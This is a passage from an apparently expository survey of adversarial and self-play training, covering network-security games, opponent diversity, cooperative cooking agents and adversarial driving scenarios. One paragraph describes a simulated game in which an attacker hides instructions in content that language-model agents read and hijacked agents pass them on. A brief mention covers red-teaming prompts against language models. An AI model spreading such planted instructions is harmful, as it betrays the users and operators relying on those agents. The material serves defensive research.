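$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The learner now gets feedback at once instead of waiting for a distant success. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the rating of the first state, which no policy can change, and that of the last, which designers can set to zero. The best response is therefore the same as before, and the learner only gets there sooner.

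*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster about a UK defence research programme in which BAE Systems developed the multiple-oracle method, reports results from this line of work. It defines exploitability as the extra payoff an attacker gets by switching from its current behaviour to the best response it can find. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE Challenge 2, where the attacker used deep reinforcement learning, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, another network simulator, where the attacker used a genetic algorithm.

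The first of these is a large improvement, but the negative number is harder to interpret. A true best response can never do worse than the attacker's current behavior, because the attacker could keep doing the same thing. A value of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones, so the search failed. Miles describes this as the desired outcome, and it is good news that an attacker which used to find a large weakness no longer finds any. But the number would also fall if the attacker's training had gone badly for an unrelated reason, and it gives no upper bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

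### CyGym and attackers with their own aims

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator built for this kind of analysis. Its case study is Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking operation that, according to US agencies, has been breaking into American critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The simulated network is made up of Windows servers, including three domain controllers, which manage everyone's logins. Each episode starts with 40% of the machines compromised. The attacker can probe for more machines or exploit the ones it knows about. The defender can scan, clean, upgrade, block connections or restore the network from a saved copy, and most of these actions interrupt useful work.

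Training a best response is hard because one action can target any subset of the machines, and 50 machines have about $10^{15}$ subsets. DOAR trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much return an action will lead to. For each machine, it scores the possible moves separately, keeps the few best, and picks one of them partly at random. It then merges the picks into a single joint action. This is much faster than checking every combination, but it can miss attacks that are only worthwhile if two machines are compromised together, a limitation acknowledged in the DOAR paper.

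The game isn't zero-sum. The attacker earns points for the machines it controls, and the defender earns points for completed work and pays for its countermeasures. The attacker's average payoffs were:

| Defender | DOAR attacker | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | 1,085 |
| Random actions | 1,429 | 1,176 |
| No defence | 1,274 | 1,237 |
| Fixed schedule of scans and resets | 840 | 1,044 |

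The trained attacker earned less than one that picked its actions at random against the fixed schedule, which scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30. It had learned to respond to DOAR's defenders, and what it learned did not transfer to a simple routine it had not trained against. A generated adversary can be as specialised as B-line. Lanier and Vorobeychik compared the trained attacker only with random attacks and no attack, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would be better to train defenders against it than against a competent script.

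The fixed schedule also held the trained attacker to its lowest payoff, but the resets destroyed so much work that the defender scored −442, compared with −38 for doing nothing and −15 for the DOAR defender. When Lanier and Vorobeychik made the work more valuable, the DOAR defender scanned less. That trade-off may be sensible for a business, but it weakens the guarantee that an equilibrium defender has in a zero-sum game, where its expected losses are limited against any adversary. Here the defender has prepared for an attacker who wants to hold machines, and a saboteur who only wanted to stop the work might do more damage.

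CyGym can also give the attacker a *zero-day*, an exploit that the defender doesn't know about. Both players know the probability distribution from which the simulator draws the exploit, so the defender can prepare for the possibilities, but only the attacker knows which one it got. The simulator has to contain every exploit it might draw, so repeated best response can find new ways to use those exploits but can't invent new ones.

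### Scaling to 10,000 machines

DOAR considers every machine before each action, which becomes too slow on a large network. A year later, *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduced MetaDOAR, which adds a small neural network to choose which machines DOAR considers. The number chosen grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, so DOAR considers 3 machines out of 1,000, or 4 out of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's recent estimates and reuses them until something nearby changes.

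Ignoring 9,996 machines could obviously mean missing the best move, and there is a bound on the damage. If the best permitted action is never worth more than $\Delta$ less than the best action overall, the policy's total return is within

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

of a true best response. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a small mistake at every step can add up to 100 times its size. The proof also assumes that the method knows the exact value of every action, which a trained critic does not, so the bound covers the pruning and none of the other errors.

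Building the table of payoffs takes up most of the computation in this method. As the network grew, the reported time for this step stayed at roughly 1 to 2 milliseconds and its memory use at about 1.4 GB, while several competing methods ran out of memory at 20,000 machines. The main loop ran for 10 to 15 iterations, and in the 1,000-machine game the equilibrium payoff had mostly settled after three.

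It is less clear whether the resulting defenders are any good. MetaDOAR had the highest "average player utility" per machine at every size, with 0.140 against DOAR's 0.070 at 1,000 machines and 0.010 against 0.006 at 10,000. With 10 machines it scored 51.5 and the runner-up 50.0, with error bars of more than 20 on both. All the error bars come from only two training runs. The measure also averages the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so a higher score could mean a better defender, a better attacker or both. The paper defines the game as zero-sum, which would make this average always zero, so the payoffs in the experiments must follow some other rule. I take MetaDOAR as evidence that the loop can run on networks of realistic size, but not yet that it produces safer defenders there.

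### Paying for the payoff table

Every new policy has to play against all the opponents found so far. If each side has $n$ policies and gains one more, the simulator must run $2n+1$ new pairs, so the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) looked for pairs that the simulator could skip.

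If neither policy in a pair has any weight in the equilibrium, a wrong payoff estimate for that pair can't give either player a reason to deviate. In one test game, each side had 21 policies but used only two of them in equilibrium, so just 80 of the 441 pairs mattered. Nobody knows in advance which pairs matter, so the method trains a model on all the payoffs measured so far, uses it to predict the rest, and mostly simulates pairs that seem likely to matter and whose payoffs are still uncertain. It also simulates some pairs chosen at random, because the model can't be relied on to identify where its own predictions are badly wrong.

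Over twelve iterations, in which each side grew from 3 to 14 policies, the method used 256 episodes to estimate payoffs, compared with 784 for simulating every pair. Neither figure includes training the policies. Exploitability is the most either player could gain by switching, as a fraction of the payoff range. In the game just described, it was 0.024 for the method and 0.036 for the full table, a difference that could easily be chance.

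Skipping simulations worked less well in Colonel Blotto, a game much like the guard's in which both sides divide five soldiers among three fields. Each side's equilibrium used 12 of its 21 policies, so 360 of the 441 pairs mattered. The method reached 0.082, compared with 0.045 for the full table. Skipping simulations therefore works best when the equilibrium uses only a few policies, and a defender that needs to mix many policies will have to simulate most of the table.

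Lanier and colleagues also ran the method on CyGym and on a new game in which the machines are language-model agents. In the new game, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agents read, and a hijacked agent can pass them on to others. The defender can audit, reprompt, reset or isolate an agent. The attacker can't see the resets, so it has to probe to find out which agents it still controls. In both games the method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating a single new pair. The tests were small, with six or seven policies on each side, and they measured exploitability only against the policies already in the table, so the score would not have reflected an attack that none of those policies used.

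## Keeping the opponent population varied

Adding opponents to a population doesn't necessarily make it more varied. A training algorithm searches for the highest reward, so a developer who runs it twenty times against the same defender tends to get twenty versions of the same attack. Suppose a defender leaves two machines poorly guarded, one worth 10 points to the attacker and the other worth 9. Every successful run ends at the first machine, so the population includes no attacks on the second, even though a real intruder might well prefer it. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a generator produces only a few kinds of behaviour.

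PSRO offers some protection, because each new attacker has to beat a defender that has already learned to stop the earlier ones. But PSRO needs a full round of training for each weakness, and an attacker that beats the current mixture by a small margin may differ only slightly from an earlier one.

Starting from different random networks may not help much either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed a varied set of poker players for *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*. Untrained networks with the default random weights of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, all behaved in much the same way, so the team had to write its own initialisation.

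Near-copies of an opponent can be hard to recognise. For example, one intruder might scan a subnet and then list the services on a machine, while another does the same steps in the opposite order. Their logs differ from the first line, but both break into the same server through the same vulnerability, so a defender that patches it stops both.

### What counts as a different opponent

The most direct way to compare two policies is to compare the probabilities they give to each action in the same situation. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the probabilities are identical. This takes little compute because it doesn't require simulating a whole episode, but it gives a large difference for the two scanning orders.

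Comparing outcomes avoids this. The developer records each attack's results, such as which machines the attacker compromised and how many alarms went off, and ignores the route. Whether two attacks count as different then depends on what the developer chose to record. If the record includes the time of day, the same attack at noon and at midnight counts as two different outcomes.

For training a defender, it is more useful to know which defenders each opponent beats. Take a set $D$ of defenders, run each opponent against all of them, and average the differences in the results:

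$$d(\mu_i,\mu_j)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\pi\in D}\bigl|\,U(\pi,\mu_i)-U(\pi,\mu_j)\,\bigr|$$

Here are three attackers from the example of the guard with three entrances, with the guard's loss to each:

| Attacker | Guard entirely at A | Guard entirely at B | Guard split evenly between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Takes a long detour to A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Walks straight to B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

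The two attackers who go to A are at distance 0, so they pose the same problem despite their different routes. The two who walk straight to an entrance are at distance 2/3. Comparing actions could easily rank the pairs the other way, because the direct attackers may act identically until the last few steps.

This measure is limited by the choice of guards in $D$. If $D$ contained only the evenly split guard, all three attackers would look identical. If another guard put a camera on the main path, the detour would become a separate problem, but the table does not show this.

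Wang and colleagues tested how well different descriptions of a policy predict its payoffs by giving a simple linear model descriptions of two poker players and having it predict the result of their match. In Kuhn poker, which has only 12 decision situations, a full list of each player's action probabilities cut the prediction error by 78% compared with always guessing the average. Summaries that a network had learned from records of play cut it by about half. With compressed versions of the players' network weights, the predictions were 10% worse than guessing the average. In Leduc poker, which has 936 situations, the learned summaries cut the error by only 9% to 19%. A more powerful model might extract more from the weights, but a developer who wants varied opponents can't assume that opponents with different weights will play differently.

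### Rewarding difference, and self-sabotage

A simple way to get varied opponents is to add a bonus to each new attacker's reward, proportional to its distance from the nearest attacker already in the population. In the example with two poorly guarded machines, a bonus of more than one point for a new target is enough to make the next attacker choose the 9-point machine.

The size of the bonus is hard to get right. The copies return if it is too small, but if it is too large, an attacker earns more by being unusual than by attacking well. The payoff distance has this problem too, since it places an attacker that loses to every defender far from one that beats them all. An intruder that breaks in and then sits idle could collect a large bonus and teach the defender nothing.

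Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use the term *self-sabotage* for cases where the training objective leads an agent to act against its own interests in the underlying game. The clearest cases come from cooperative games. A method called *adversarial diversity* trains agents to score well with copies of themselves and badly with the other agents in the population (*cross-play*). A low cross-play score is supposed to show that the agents have found incompatible ways of playing. In a small kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained this way scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 in cross-play. They scored low in cross-play because they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish, not because they had found different ways to cook. CoMeDi, a later method meant to prevent such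 sabotage, had the same problem, with scores of 220 and 2.

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to allow only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner. They illustrate it with a game in which the victim chooses A or B and the adversary chooses C, D or E. If the adversary chooses E, both players lose a point whatever the victim does. An adversary rewarded for hurting the victim always picks E, so the victim can't learn anything. But E is never the best response, so under the remedy the adversary can't use it. Against a victim that plays A, the adversary now picks D, which scores badly with A but is the best response to B. The victim can counter this by choosing A and B equally often, which secures an average of at least 0.5 against any permitted partner.

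Checking the rule directly would mean searching through all possible partners. *Rational policy gradient* builds it into training instead. Each agent with an adversarial objective gets a private training partner, called a *manipulator*, and learns mainly to score as well as possible with that partner. The manipulator adjusts its own play to steer what the agent learns. One update has four steps:

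1. Copy each agent and let the copy take a few learning steps with its manipulator.
2. Have the updated copies play each other, and measure the objective, such as a low cross-play score.
3. Calculate how a small change in the manipulator's play would have altered that result by way of the copy's learning, and change the manipulator accordingly.
4. Let the real agent take one learning step with the updated manipulator.

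The developer discards the manipulators after training.

With this change, agents trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 in the small kitchen both with copies of themselves and in cross-play, which suggests that the kitchen offers hardly any truly different ways to play. In a game where partners have to collect coins of the same colour, the agents did diverge, each specialising in one colour. Mismatched pairs first picked up different coins, then switched to matching ones for a partial reward. The method also found a real weakness in an ordinary self-play agent. It scored 240 with its copy but only 4.6 with a partner that moved anticlockwise around the kitchen, because it relied on everyone moving clockwise.

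Agents trained with varied opponents were still vulnerable to some attacks. In a version of the coin game where players can't see each other, the agent trained for diversity scored 0.98 in training but 0.25 against an attack designed to maximise its *regret*, the gap between the score it got and the score it could have got. A plain self-play agent did little worse, at 0.16, while an agent trained directly against regret-maximising partners scored 0.84.

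Whether this applies to hostile opponents depends on the attacker's reward. In a zero-sum game, an attacker that minimises the defender's score is already maximising its own, so ordinary adversarial training satisfies the rule automatically. Self-sabotage becomes possible when the attacker's reward includes something other than damage, such as a diversity bonus. The rule would then exclude the idle intruder, because idling is not a best response to any defender that leaves something worth attacking. But the main experiments used cooperative games and populations of only two policies, so the method's value for generating attackers is still mostly a prediction.

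### The best attacker in each cell

*Quality-diversity search* handles strength and variety separately instead of combining them in a single reward. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune presented in 2015. The developer picks a few features of behaviour as the axes of a grid. For network intruders, one axis might be the number of machines the intruder touches and the other the number of alarms it sets off. The search starts with some random attackers and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. It then repeatedly picks an attacker from the grid, changes it slightly and runs the new version in the simulator. The new version goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds an attacker that does less damage.

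An ordinary search would discard a quiet intruder that does moderate damage in favor of a noisy one that does more. Here the two are in different cells, so the search keeps both. An idle intruder can occupy a cell, but only until the search finds a more damaging attacker with the same features. The stored attackers are also useful starting points, because a small change to a noisy attacker may produce the first quiet one that works.

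The search finds variety only along the axes the developer chose. A grid based on path length would keep both the direct attacker and the one that detours to entrance A, although they pose the same problem. A grid that left out the choice of entrance might keep only attacks on A. Adding axes quickly increases the computation needed, since ten intervals on each of two features make 100 cells, while ten on each of six make a million. Rainbow Teaming applies this kind of grid search to prompts that attack language models.

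### One network for many strategies

If a developer trains twenty attackers separately, each has to learn basic skills from scratch before it can learn anything distinctive. *Neural population learning*, which Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) introduced in *NeuPL*, stores the whole population in one network. Besides the usual observation, the network receives a list of weights that determines which member of the population it acts as. These are the weights on the opponents that this member trains against. With all the weight on member 1, for example, the network learns a best response to member 1, and with equal weights on members 1 and 2, it learns a best response to that mixture.

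All the members keep training together, whereas PSRO freezes each policy when its round ends. The developer sets a maximum population size, but the spare members start with identical codes, so they behave identically. In the version based on equilibrium weights, a new member gets a distinct code only after the previous member has become part of the equilibrium. This keeps the population from filling up with redundant attackers.

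Liu and colleagues tested the method in a game where two players collect rock, paper and scissors items on a grid, then compare what they have. Each player sees only a small area of the grid. Three members of the population learned to specialise in one item each. A later member learned to watch its opponent and counter its choice, and the next learned to deceive an opponent that watches.

Liu and colleagues compared whole populations by measuring which side won when each played its best mixture of members against the other. A NeuPL population of eight beat PSRO populations of eight, even those that had received twice as much training. Sharing skills seems to be the reason, because learners that started from random weights failed to beat mixtures of the stronger policies even after long training, while those that started with parts of the shared network succeeded. This is another reason to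 be wary of claims of low exploitability that rest on a failed search for a winning opponent.

When the maximum population size was larger, the number of distinct members levelled off at 12. Liu and colleagues suspect that reliable ways to beat the population had become too hard to find, so the game may have more than 12 worthwhile strategies. Members that share a network might also all miss the same strategies, which is less likely with separate networks.

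A later version of NeuPL, Simplex-NeuPL, sometimes draws the opponent weights at random instead of calculating them. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this makes the policy more robust, including against opponents of unequal strength.

### Gigaflow: drivers with different priorities

A developer can also vary the opponents' behaviour by varying their rewards. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. One network controls all the moving cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 at a time. Each earns rewards for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights, but the simulator randomly draws the weights on these rewards for each one. The network receives the weights of the road user it is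 controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with road users that behave unpredictably. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. The resulting driver was trained without human driving data, but it beat the best specialised systems on three established benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault.

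In a longer simulation, the driver averaged 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. But the researchers had set all road users in this test to prioritise safety and reduced the random noise in vehicle movement, so the figure applies to considerate traffic. The training traffic was rougher, and some drivers cared little about collisions, but none earned a reward for causing one. The benchmark results also don't show how much of the benefit came from varied drivers and how much from an enormous amount of practice.

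### The attempt to reproduce it

In August 2026, three researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia reported an attempt to build a similar system. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two networks, one using a design close to Gigaflow's (Deep Sets) and the other a Transformer, the design behind most language models. Both did far worse on CARLA, where the top driving score is 100:

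| Set of CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

This attempt to repeat Gigaflow's result used networks about a tenth the size, trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. They trained on a map of Tartu, where the team hopes to deploy the system, while Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. Because of these differences, the low scores don't refute the original result, but they do show that randomised rewards and self-play are not enough by themselves.

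Several failures came from the rewards. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red light's stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The Transformer sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line, which accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest came from a mismatch between the two simulators' rules for when a car has run a red light. The cars also often failed to halt at stop signs, because the team had given no reward for doing so.

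In another failure, more relevant to opponent populations, a car would pull out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching, both would brake, and neither would move again. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In training, the same network had controlled both cars in such encounters.

The randomised rewards produced varied behaviour. Each driver's penalty for collisions had a weight between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one driver with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, although independent draws would put one in only about 19% of pairs. Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road also did so more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the size of the penalty made no difference, so most of the range produced equally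 careful drivers.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) object that Gigaflow relied on randomisation alone to produce rare situations. Their simulator adds rule-based elements such as jaywalkers, crashed cars and construction zones, bringing back hand-written behaviour to supplement self-play. A follow-up from the same company, *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards and ways of moving. It scored 0.631 on a test of how realistic its simulated traffic was, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow and 0.604 for a version in which all road users shared the same rewards and dynamics. Realistic traffic isn't necessarily challenging, but Chang and colleagues also found that training among all three types produced a better driver than training among vehicles alone. The gain was largest where the driver had to interact closely with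 other road users.

### How large a population must be

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument about how many opponents a learner needs. If all the strategies in chess were stacked by strength, the stack would be narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top. There are few ways to lose to everyone or to play almost perfectly, but an enormous number of mediocre styles, many of which beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

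In the idealised version, the strategies form layers, and each strategy beats everything in the layers below its own. Suppose the population contains a complete layer and the learner finds a strategy that beats every member. The new strategy must come from a higher layer, because one from the same layer would have to beat itself and one from a lower layer would lose. The learner has therefore made progress. If the population contains only part of a layer, the learner can cycle through the same strategies, as in plain self-play. A population as large as the largest layer is enough to prevent this, and a smaller population is enough if the learner starts above that layer.

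Real games don't divide this neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies by *Nash clustering*. They find an equilibrium of the game, put the strategies it uses in the top cluster, remove them and repeat with the rest. A population that contains a complete cluster gives a similar guarantee of progress.

They tested the idea on samples of strategies from real games, usually with about 1,000 players per game. Small populations led to cycling, but above a critical size the learner reached the best strategy in almost all experiments. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) ran a similar test on real-world chess data and found that the smallest sufficient population did not always match the size of the largest cluster.

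The argument assumes a finite, two-player, zero-sum game with no chance in the outcomes. It also assumes that both players have the same options, though a game with unequal roles can qualify if the players swap sides and play again. Network defence doesn't meet these assumptions, because it involves chance and its attackers have their own aims. Even when the assumptions hold, finding the size of the widest layer requires searching the whole game, and tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies.

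Some games also have no narrow top. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because a strong player has to mix more and more strategies. Similarly, with 50 entrances, the guard would need to train on attacks at all 50, however skilled the attackers were. By contrast, one game that Lanier and colleagues tested needed only a couple of policies. A network could resemble either kind of game, so a developer can't assume that a few very strong attackers will be enough.

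## Opponent models learned from recorded behaviour

Most of the populations in the last section have a fixed number of members, but a *generative adversary model* can supply a new opponent for every episode. One way to build such a model is to train a network to imitate recorded players, with an extra input that controls whose style it imitates. Setting that input to a new value produces a new opponent, which may not match anyone in the recordings.

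The recordings can come from people or from programs. The developer doesn't have to write a reward for the opponent, which helps when nobody knows what a real adversary wants.

### From recordings to new players

The best-documented examples use a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The *encoder* condenses a recording of a player's game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that represents the player's strategy. The *decoder* takes $z$ and everything the player has seen and done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The decoder is therefore a policy that changes with $z$.

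The encoder doesn't pick a single $z$. It gives a bell-shaped (normal) distribution of likely values, written $q(z\mid\tau)$ for a recording $\tau$. In training, the program draws a $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder has to predict the recorded actions $a_t$ from it. The training loss for one recording is

$$L(\tau) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

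where $p$ is the decoder's probability and $\tau_{<t}$ is the game up to that point. The first term is large when the decoder gives low probability to what the player really did. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every recording. The developer sets its weight, $\lambda$.

If $\lambda$ were zero, the encoder could give every recording its own code, far from all the others. The decoder would reproduce the recordings well but would not have been trained on the codes in between, so a random $z$ would probably decode into nonsense. If $\lambda$ is too large, all recordings get the same distribution and $z$ carries no information about strategy. An intermediate value of $\lambda$ makes the distributions overlap, so most codes near zero decode into sensible play.

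To create an opponent, the developer sets the encoder aside, draws $z$ from the standard normal distribution and keeps it fixed for an episode while the decoder chooses the actions. The next episode gets a new $z$. Writing $\mu_z$ for the resulting policy, the learner's task is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[U(\pi,\mu_z)\big]$$

This is the average-case objective again, except that the normal distribution has replaced the list of weights and the population is now infinite.

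An infinite population of generated opponents can still miss a strategy. Suppose the guard with three entrances has recordings only of attackers who went to A or B. Codes between the two groups may decode into attackers who sometimes choose A and sometimes B. But during training, any probability the decoder gave to C raised the loss, because it left less for the recorded actions. Attacks on C will therefore be rare or absent, however many codes the developer draws.

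### Cooking with strangers

This way of training began with a cooperative problem. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method for training an agent to play Overcooked with people it has never met. Agents trained by self-play often struggle with unfamiliar partners. One such agent relied on everyone moving clockwise. Recordings of people playing would help, but the main test used two kitchens, with only 15 recorded games for one and 38 for the other.

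Liang and colleagues therefore relied mostly on simulated cooks. They took populations from three existing methods, had the members of each population play 100,000 games with one another, and trained an autoencoder with 16-number codes on the games. They then trained one agent with partners drawn from the autoencoder and another with partners from the original population. Both agents depended on the same simulated cooks, so a difference in their scores would come from how the partners were produced.

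Eighty people recruited online played one-minute rounds with the agents in random order. These are the average scores:

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, used directly | Counter Circuit, through the model | Multi-strategy Counter, used directly | Multi-strategy Counter, through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP (self-play agents saved at several stages) | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
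| MEP (agents rewarded for varied actions) | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recordings of people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

(In the last row, "used directly" means that the partner was a simple imitation of the recorded people.)

The autoencoder raised the score for every simulated population, although the small gain for MEP in Counter Circuit could be due to chance. It was less useful with only human recordings. In the harder kitchen, the resulting agent did worse than one trained with simple imitation, though this difference could also be due to chance.

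Combining the two sources worked best. Liang and colleagues started with the model trained on MEP's games and adjusted it slightly on the human ones. They then ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the codes, and drew partners from around that average instead of around zero. The resulting agent had the highest scores in both kitchens, 91.1 and 93.1, although its lead over simple imitation in the harder kitchen was not statistically significant. A few recordings of the right people can thus usefully adjust a model trained mostly on simulated games.

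The CoMeDi row shows the problem with entrance C. Cooks in Multi-strategy Counter can make onion soup or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. CoMeDi's population never learned to use tomatoes, so the model trained on its games didn't either, and both agents did poorly with people.

### Searching for difficult partners

When the codes are random, the learner spends many episodes with partners it already works well with. GOAT, which Chaudhary and colleagues built on the same kind of model, looks for partners that still cause trouble. It works as follows:

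1. Train an autoencoder on games between simulated cooks, then freeze the decoder so that its weights never change again.
2. Draw a random $z$ and pass it to a small network, the *searcher*, which turns it into another code $z'$.
3. Give $z'$ to the decoder to produce a partner.
4. Have the partner play one game with a copy of itself and one with the learner.
5. Subtract the second score from the first to get the regret.
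6. Adjust the searcher to find codes with higher regret, adjust the learner to reduce it, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, the regret is

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\mu_{z'}) = U(\mu_{z'},\mu_{z'}) - U(\pi,\mu_{z'})$$

If a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 30 with the learner, the regret is 70, and the learner evidently has room to improve. The regret is zero for a partner that scores zero with everyone.

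Chaudhary and colleagues also tried a searcher that minimised the learner's score. It kept returning to one small region of codes, including one for a cook who stood still in a corner. No learner can improve much with such a partner. The regret-based searcher moved from region to region, presumably because the learner kept improving with the partners in each one.

The partner's score with its own copy stands in for the best score anyone could get with it, but it can be too low. Two cooks who only fetch onions would never deliver a soup, for example, but one of them could do well with a partner who handles the rest. The estimated regret for such a cook would be zero or negative, so the searcher would avoid a partner that the learner ought to meet.

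Freezing the decoder prevents the searcher from training partners to sabotage. A partner could achieve high regret by recognising its own copy through a secret signal and sabotaging everyone else, much like the cooks who blocked the plate dispenser. If the searcher could change the decoder's weights, it would be rewarded for producing such partners. A frozen decoder has only learned to imitate cooperative games, so the searcher can choose among its styles of play but can't add new ones. Extreme codes might still decode into odd behaviour, so GOAT also limits how far the searcher can move from the normal distribution.

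In a test with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA or plain MEP, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to all three being close to the best possible score. The experiment therefore supports searching rather than drawing at random in only one of the two kitchens. The comparison used the version of GAMMA trained on MEP's games, not the version adjusted to human recordings, which had scored highest in the earlier study.

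### When the other player is hostile

GAMMA and GOAT were both tested on cooperation, with people who wanted the agent to succeed and often adapted to it. These scores are not evidence that a defender trained the same way would withstand an attacker, and the method itself would have to change for that use.

The regret formula needs a new first term, because an attacker can't play both sides of an attack. The natural replacement is the best score that any defender could get against that attacker:

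$$\text{regret}(\pi,\mu_z) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\mu_z) - U(\pi,\mu_z)$$

This takes much more computation, because it requires either a best response to every attacker the searcher proposes or a strong reference defender whose score can serve as an estimate.

Suppose the guard puts all its effort into entrance A. An attacker who goes to B always gets in, but a guard at B would have stopped it, so the regret is 1. A second attacker has a pass that no guard can refuse. It also always gets in, but no other split of effort would have helped, so the regret is 0. A search for maximum damage would rate the two attackers equally, but a search for maximum regret would pick the first, which the guard can learn to stop.

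Freezing the decoder also has a greater drawback when training a defender than when training a cook. Sabotage in the kitchen is a flaw in the training method, but a defender trains to withstand it. A decoder fitted to real attacks and then frozen is less likely to exploit bugs in the simulator, so its attacks are more realistic, but it is also unlikely to produce an attack that differs much from the recorded ones. This limitation matters more for the defender because an intruder has a reason to try something different, whereas the next person to play in the kitchen will probably resemble earlier players.

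### Dangerous road users

Driving researchers already use learned models to generate hostile opponents. Here the defender is a car controlled by a policy in training, and the adversary is another vehicle that tries to make it crash. Unlike Gigaflow, most work on dangerous traffic starts from recordings. A common source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds more than 500 hours of driving in American cities, divided into nine-second scenes. It contains almost no crashes, so a model that imitates this traffic drives much like ordinary people, and the developer has to find a way to make it dangerous.

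CAT, a 2023 method, has become the usual baseline. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes its calculation. A traffic model uses the first second of a recorded scene to generate several paths that a nearby vehicle might take. For each path, the program multiplies the probability that a driver would take it, the probability that the trained car would respond in a particular way, and the probability that the two would then collide. The highest-scoring path replaces the recorded one. As in GOAT, a learned model supplies the possible behaviours and a search selects the one that is hardest for the learner.

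Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, describe a recurring conflict between hostility and realism. A generator optimized only for collisions may send vehicles off the road or through physically impossible turns, while one restricted to ordinary driving may seldom threaten anybody. Their generator is a diffusion model that plans the movements of all the vehicles together, and the developer can steer these plans as the model refines them. To create a dangerous scene, the program alternates between changing the attackers' plans to make things worse for the trained car and changing the car's plan to make things better for it.

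Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured the conflict between realism and hostility with SAGE, a generator whose hostility a developer can adjust. They first tested attackers on a car that repeats its recorded path without reacting to them. SAGE caused a crash in 16% of scenes at its most realistic setting, 50% at its middle setting and 76% at its most hostile. CAT reached 95% and an attacker based on hand-written rules reached 100%, but both crossed road lines far more, with penalties of 9.1 and 7.7, compared with 1.1 for SAGE at its most hostile.

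SAGE's realism lowered its success rate much less against a trained car that could react. In that test, CAT succeeded in 30% of scenes and SAGE in 28%. The rule-based attacker still succeeded in 66%, but its penalty for physically implausible motion was more than 40 times SAGE's.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

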